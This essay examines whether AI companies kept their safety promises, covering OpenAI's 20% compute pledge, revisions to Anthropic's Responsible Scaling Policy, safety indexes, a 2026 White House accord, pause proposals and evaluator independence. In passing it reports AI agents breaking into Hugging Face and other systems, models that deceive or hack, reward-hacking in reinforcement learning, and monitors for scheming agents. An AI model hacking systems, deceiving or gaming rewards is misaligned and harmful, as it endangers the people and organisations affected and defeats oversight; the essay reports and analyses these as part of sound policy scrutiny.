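The method can also be too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, although only eight made models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. The average score of 53.3% therefore measures how much the companies published that looks like evidence of keeping their promises, and doesn't show that they kept about half of them.

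OpenAI got the top score even though, during the period the researchers scored, it set up its best-known safety team, made it an unusually large promise and then disbanded it. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for trust and safety teams, because only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave theirs enough resources or authority. But OpenAI did get the point for advancing safety research.

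### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), the company wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. It promised to devote to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power that AI researchers need for experiments.

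The promise leaves a lot open. "Secured to date" bases the amount on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. For example, if its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total. The company also promised the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the new team, and it expected many other teams to contribute. It didn't say how it would divide the amount over the four years.

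In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work all said it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received an ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and the managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" and most of it in the fourth.

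The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team lasted less than a year, so it never reached the fourth year, when the last of those readings would have given it a larger share. A determined defender of OpenAI could still argue that 1% to 2% fits that reading.

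Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not reply to his request for comment. But Leike complained under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board, including Sutskever, tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

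Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike by promising to "keep elevating our safety work". The approach they described relied much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about controlling future ones. That change may have been sensible, but OpenAI could still have given the promised computing power to the new approach and said so publicly, and it doesn't seem to have done either.

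The pledge had already been useful to OpenAI by then. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, and 20% of a leading laboratory's computing power is attractive to people who need chips. OpenAI got that benefit immediately but would have supplied most of the computing power later. Nobody outside the company could punish it for breaking the pledge, so the pledge did little to bind it.

Broken promises don't prove that the people who broke them were never concerned, because someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still give the chips to another team. According to Kahn's sources, Mira Murati, who had signed the extinction statement, was involved in the decisions to refuse chips. She didn't respond to his questions.

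### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause releasing models as well as developing them.

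Such a promise could have been a strong signal of concern, because it would cost most when Anthropic had a powerful new model to sell. But Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and it has done so repeatedly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions, of which these matter most here:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three; signs that a model can act autonomously lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
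| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals, risk reports and conditional promises replace the general promise to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers |
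| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes look like ordinary maintenance. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to four small lapses in the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. Its view that the three-month deadline had encouraged hurried tests is plausible. The insider exemption is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that weapon-makers were more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it through an employee. But it introduced the exemption in the same month it first applied the stricter safeguards to a model, so it relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

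The 2026 rewrite is much more important. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do anyway from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says about the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models had started to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous result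 could not persuade them.

Anthropic's second reason was that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

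Competition connects these reasons. Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the same problem as in the two-company race.

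The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had to keep it, since it concedes that a situation in which it pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The timing is awkward too. In a risk report published two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult.

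*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving an Anthropic insider's personal views, defends the change. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic didn't break its word, since it withdrew the promise openly and under its own rules. But the promise was weaker than it sounded for two and a half years, while Anthropic was using its reputation for care to recruit researchers.

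A company that expects to break a promise does less harm by saying so in advance than by leaving the promise in place until it is tested. Even so, anyone using promises to judge concern can't learn from the old policy what Anthropic would have done if a pause had required a large sacrifice.

### What remains of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

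These promises don't cover the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also judges for itself whether it is ahead and how good its rivals' safeguards are, usually without enough information to be sure.

The definition of "highly capable" matters too. A model can qualify if AI doubles the speed of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this wouldn't count if progress was steady overall, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that some other obstacle must then be offsetting the acceleration, and might continue to do so. That is a fair way to detect runaway progress, but a laboratory could depend on AI for most of its research without reaching this part of the threshold.

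The goals that replaced the old promise have had some effect. Anthropic planned to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, one at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, so this is modest evidence. In November it also postponed a training run, though it had not promised to.

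The old policy also achieved more than its end suggests. Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union then made it compulsory to publish some kind of framework. This is probably the best documented case of the race to the top, but companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments.

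### The AI Safety Index

OpenAI weakened its safety framework before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's Amodei expressed a similar worry about competition early in 2026, when both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

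In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, a report card on nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

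Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

| Company | Result | Completed the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (first) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth | Yes |
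| xAI | Failed; seventh, down from fourth | No |
| DeepSeek | Failed | No |
| Mistral | Failed | No |

Alibaba didn't complete the survey either. The companies did worst on existential safety. The reviewers gave them credit for trying to understand what happens inside their models and for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but judged that these measures couldn't stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

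The institute has campaigned on catastrophic risk for years, and its reviewers include prominent researchers who share its fears, such as Stuart Russell, so it isn't a neutral examiner. People with those views will naturally think a C+ is generous. Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight models, since its customers add their own safety controls. It also said it was a risk for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. But the complaint about open-weight models doesn't explain the low grades of companies that don't release their weights.

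All three companies that failed had ignored the survey. They may be careless, or they may just publish less. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their zeros. The two studies put the same three companies at the top, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both depend heavily on what companies disclose.

The finding that companies weakened their commitments is better supported than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Anthropic also confirmed the change to its framework in its own announcement. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger can still accept that companies promised to stop under certain conditions and now promise less.

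### The 2026 accord

The American government's next attempt was also voluntary. On September 29, 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

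1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

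The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump, who thinks AI companies should police themselves, called it "morally binding". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek objected that morality is perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

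Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them, and let the public check the results. The accord does best on fit. It is aimed at developers of frontier models, so companies that barely develop models aren't asked to guard their weights. It also adds xAI, which hadn't joined the 2023 commitments, but lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which had.

The one-page accord is clearer about who should check whom than about what they should find. According to Mascellino, it sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop, whereas the old pause promises were at least meant to set one. One company could give its auditor full access for six months and another could allow a two-week visit, and both could say they had complied.

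The outside auditor is the biggest improvement, because in 2023 nobody had the job of checking whether the companies did what they promised. Amodei sees it as similar to the embedded evaluators he had already proposed. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the findings stay there, the public will be no better able than in 2023 to tell a company with excellent controls from one with none.

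Internal checks also need somebody willing to act on them. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking other systems. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but it would have to overrule management, which OpenAI's directors tried in 2023 with poor results.

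In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Signing therefore required little change. It also didn't require a company to believe that AGI is dangerous, so Huang could sign alongside Amodei.

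## Whether companies give up speed or revenue for safety

The signatories of the White House accord agreed to change very little. Anthropic made bigger sacrifices in 2026, when it turned down a powerful customer and postponed a new model, while OpenAI paused some of its work on new models. But most of the two companies' offers to slow down depended on their rivals or on governments.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

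Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The dates below come from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26, and five days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label stops defence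 contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and has won one case and lost the other. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the dissenting judge's reply that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest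 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, and reports that Lin's ruling was still in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The contract was small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was earning $200 million in little more than a day. The label probably cost Anthropic more than losing the contract did, since a contractor that has to stop using Claude in its military work may find it simpler to use another model for everything. Anthropic also made an enemy of a government that could investigate it, a few months before it planned to sell shares.

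In return, Anthropic got a reputation for keeping to its limits under pressure. The value of that reputation is hard to estimate, but it could be high because some researchers care a lot about military work. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its deal with the Pentagon, so keeping to these limits gives Amodei a very strong example of a practice that attracts recruits. Still, a company interested only in money would probably have found a less expensive way to appeal to researchers.

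The two courts also disagreed about why officials acted against Anthropic. Lin found that they wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, while the appeals court found that they were reacting to the contract term. If Lin is right, part of what Anthropic suffered was punishment for speaking out, which it may not have expected when it refused.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up a lot of money and political favour for a principle, without waiting for rivals to do the same. But both prohibitions limit what customers can do with a model that obeys them, so they address misuse, and to some extent the concentration of power, much more than the risk of losing control of a model. In February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth, Anthropic also withdrew its general promise to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready.

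### The calls to slow down

Anthropic was already discussing a slowdown in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code in its codebase. It wanted several leading laboratories to agree on what would start and end a pause, and who would oversee it. It conceded that one company could pause more easily, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever carried on. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

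OpenAI acted next, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company paused parts of its frontier-model development. In late September, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models, which may be the same pause.

This was a real interruption, but it is only modest evidence of concern about AGI. Any company whose product had just broken into another firm's servers would want to find out why before continuing, if only because it could be sued. OpenAI also stayed at the frontier. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and revealed five days later that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

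Between those two announcements, on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His criticism included his own employer, which makes it more candid than a warning about rivals, though "much longer" doesn't specify when to slow down. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", an AI that helps develop more AI. Two days later, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

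Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. The Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building better AI had convinced him that pacing was necessary. He explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't plan, deceive or hack to any serious extent, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026 if they had another year or two.

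That is a better reason than most for changing one's mind, because it includes a purpose for the extra time. But it also justifies speed while Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI and caution once Anthropic had taken the lead.

Anthropic committed itself to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The other two, common speed limits in democratic countries and coordination with China, would slow progress but need other companies and governments to take part. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf noted, but praising the plan required no sacrifice from them, because its most demanding parts depend on everyone else's agreement.

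### Limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

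Such a limit needs a measure that every company can apply. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that laboratories can calculate consistently if they use the same text and count words the same way.

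Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection concerns reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests. A model can become a much better programmer this way without getting any better at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity hardly changes. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models with reinforcement learning. The agent in the racing game learned its bad habit that way too, so the limit might encourage a kind of training that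 is prone to such mistakes.

Kaplan's criticism is technically sensible. It would also be a convenient way to delay an agreement, because companies that wanted to avoid a limit could argue for years about how to measure it. Publishing the figures counts slightly against that suspicion, and a deadline for the two companies to choose a measure would count against it more.

A fixed limit on capability helps companies that are behind, because the leader has to wait at the ceiling while they catch up, whereas slowing everyone equally keeps the leader ahead. OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic in the autumn, proposed a ceiling, and Amodei's September essay emphasised speed. Neither proposal fits its company's interests perfectly, because OpenAI's ceiling would rise as safeguards improved, and Amodei's legislative outline also included capability levels that no company could pass until safety had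 kept up.

### What each company did alone

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did or promised alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's contract terms | |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused parts of its frontier-model development | |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Promised to let in embedded evaluators | Common limits on speed; coordination with China |
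| November 30 | OpenAI | | Agreed limits on capability |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Postponed a training run; adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | A law with longer waits and limits on capability |
| December 4 | Anthropic | Published its perplexity figures | A shared measure of capability |

In his November essay, Amodei called Anthropic's voluntary actions "first steps" towards the law he was proposing, and said the company hoped to "formalize" them "over time". Until it does, Anthropic can drop them, as it dropped its promise to pause.

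Postponing the training run by at least six weeks is the clearest sacrifice of speed on the list, and its size depends on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At the new speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12, or in anything from eight to 18. The delay sacrificed less progress than that, because Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the run with a better design.

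Anthropic had itself sped up while asking the world to slow down, and METR roughly guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is consistent with Amodei's fear that AI is speeding up its own development. A six-week delay is also small compared with what Anthropic gained from the acceleration, because at twice the earlier speed, a year brings an extra 12 months of progress measured at the old rate.

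Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it suffers in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Anthropic's record in 2026 supports his view. For example, it delayed the general release of Mythos, but then launched a model of the same class within about two months.

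### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic quickly began to keep its promise about evaluators. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff had started to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

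Karpf isn't convinced by Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to bank supervisors, because the law places supervisors in banks and backs them with heavy fines. He thinks the evaluators will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also asks who will pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

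*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors invest in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the foundation always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, which may be the strongest objection.

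Despite these ties, METR has published criticism of Anthropic that an evaluator who only wanted to please the company would have left out. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of automated AI research, and said it expected the company to revise its public report. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

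A second METR study, published the same day, showed the weaknesses of the arrangement. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the details could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who wants slower progress, but a company guarding its trade secrets would give the same reason. Either way, the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it can't see.

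Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But the split would have been one of the study's most useful numbers for judging whether the company gives up speed for safety. After OpenAI broke its 20% promise, it would also have been an easy way for Anthropic to show that it was different.

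METR disclosed two more things that bear on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a mild version of what Karpf had predicted in September. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Embedded evaluators are therefore a real concession, since Anthropic has let in people who contradict it in public. They also partly extend what it was already doing, since METR had been reviewing its risk reports for a year and started the eleven-week study a month before Amodei's promise. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever METR published, would answer much of Gyges' criticism, as would a law that let the government choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic has set itself a December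 15 deadline to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### The timing of the share listings

The share listings also make critics suspicious of the calls to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

The events of the summer explain the timing at least as well. OpenAI had no reason to publish "An Alien Mind" in the spring, before its agents had attacked anybody. Anthropic also postponed its training run and asked for a much stricter law eleven days after its shares began trading on November 19. If the September essay had been only a sales pitch, Amodei could have dropped the subject once investors had paid.

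The same dates also suggest that Anthropic was careful about when it made its sacrifice, though not that the sacrifice was fake. The company called for slower progress before the sale but postponed the run only after raising $81.3 billion, and investors who bought in the offering didn't know about the delay when they paid.

Karpf's complaint about going public is hard to answer in full. Going public raises money for computing power, but it also gives thousands of people a reason to want faster growth. The usual defence, that a company needs the money to stay at the frontier, could justify nearly any commercial decision.

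### Offers that depend on rivals

The expected cost of a conditional offer depends on how likely the rivals are to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down would cost a company $10 billion and that it sees a 2% chance of all its rivals agreeing. The expected cost of making the offer is then $200 million, the same amount as the Pentagon contract. If the company thinks agreement is impossible, it expects the offer to cost nothing.

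Companies might not give up much even under an agreement. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good argument for coordination, because rivals are more likely to accept a deal that doesn't hurt them commercially. But it also means that offering such a deal is weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety.

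The companies have two serious replies. The first is that rivals that agree to delay or limit their products risk being treated as a cartel under competition law, however good their reasons. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. This explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't signed an agreement, but not why none of them has slowed down more by itself, since the law doesn't stop a company from training its next model later.

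The second reply, which Anthropic gave in June, is that the lead would pass to less careful firms. This argument is strongest in a close race, which the companies are in. But Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leader has room for at least a short pause. Amodei also weakens the reply in a footnote to his November essay, where he says that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic could still raise its rivals' standards from second place, it has less reason to insist on being first.

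A company that means its conditional offer can make it more believable by stating in advance which rivals would have to agree, how much it would slow down and who would check. It can also lobby for the conditions it says it needs. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose opponents Brockman had helped to fund, warned in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

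Anthropic's evaluators are also some evidence that its offer to slow down is sincere. An agreement to slow down is useless unless somebody can confirm that everyone is keeping it, and a company that secretly hoped its offer would fail would have little reason to build the means of checking. But outsiders can't confirm a slowdown without knowing how a laboratory uses its computing power, and Anthropic says it can't publish that information.

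## Who pays for safety research and what it buys

Outsiders can often see whom a laboratory gives money to, even though they can't see how it divides its computing power. They still have to separate what a donor has announced from what it has formally approved and what researchers have received, because donors tend to announce much more than they pay.

### The first donors

Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was founded. Galef (2015) described the aim as "keeping AI beneficial to humanity". According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, most of the money would fund technical research and the rest would fund work in economics, law, ethics and policy. By July, 37 research groups had received a total of $7 million (Fortune, 2015).

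Part of that $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says the institute had planned to give about $6 million in this round, so Open Philanthropy presumably made up the difference.

The field was so small that modest sums changed it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million of Elon Musk's funding. The University of Oxford expected this to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on how to respond to smarter-than-human machines (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

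Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre. He now gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where independent assessors recommend grants. According to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, the donors' priorities guide these assessors but don't bind them. Tallinn also sits on a small committee with the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. This committee can make grants that nobody has applied for.

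All three donors also invested in AI companies. Musk and Tallinn owned shares in DeepMind, and Moskovitz joined the 2021 funding round for Anthropic that Tallinn led. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. A worried donor might reasonably want a voice inside a laboratory, but someone seeking a profit might invest in the same companies, so it is hard to tell the motive from the investment. Musk's gift to academics is stronger evidence of concern, because it could not earn him a return.

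### What companies give to outsiders

The main joint programme is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 groups, chosen from over 100 applicants, that had received more than $5 million between them. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against the people using them.

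Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The forum, which is the AI companies' own association, now runs a fund that is supposed to support independent tests of those companies' models.

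The Alignment Project, a British government programme, keeps its donors further from the decisions. OpenAI promised it $7.5 million in February 2026, and Business Today (2026) reports that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant. The government's AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the programme has more than £27 million and has funded 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its money would support more vetted teams without affecting which projects the institute picks. The company also said it wanted outside researchers to pursue "complementary approaches" to its own.

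Companies can also support research with their own products. In October, Britain put £100 million into a laboratory that will work on AI and biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access, not cash. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, since the price of using a model normally includes a profit. They may still be very useful to a biologist who needs a frontier model, because only a few companies can supply one.

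### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is by far the largest donor. It has announced $25 billion for disease research and "AI resilience" but gave no date. In March it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

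Much of this money has nothing to do with AGI risk.

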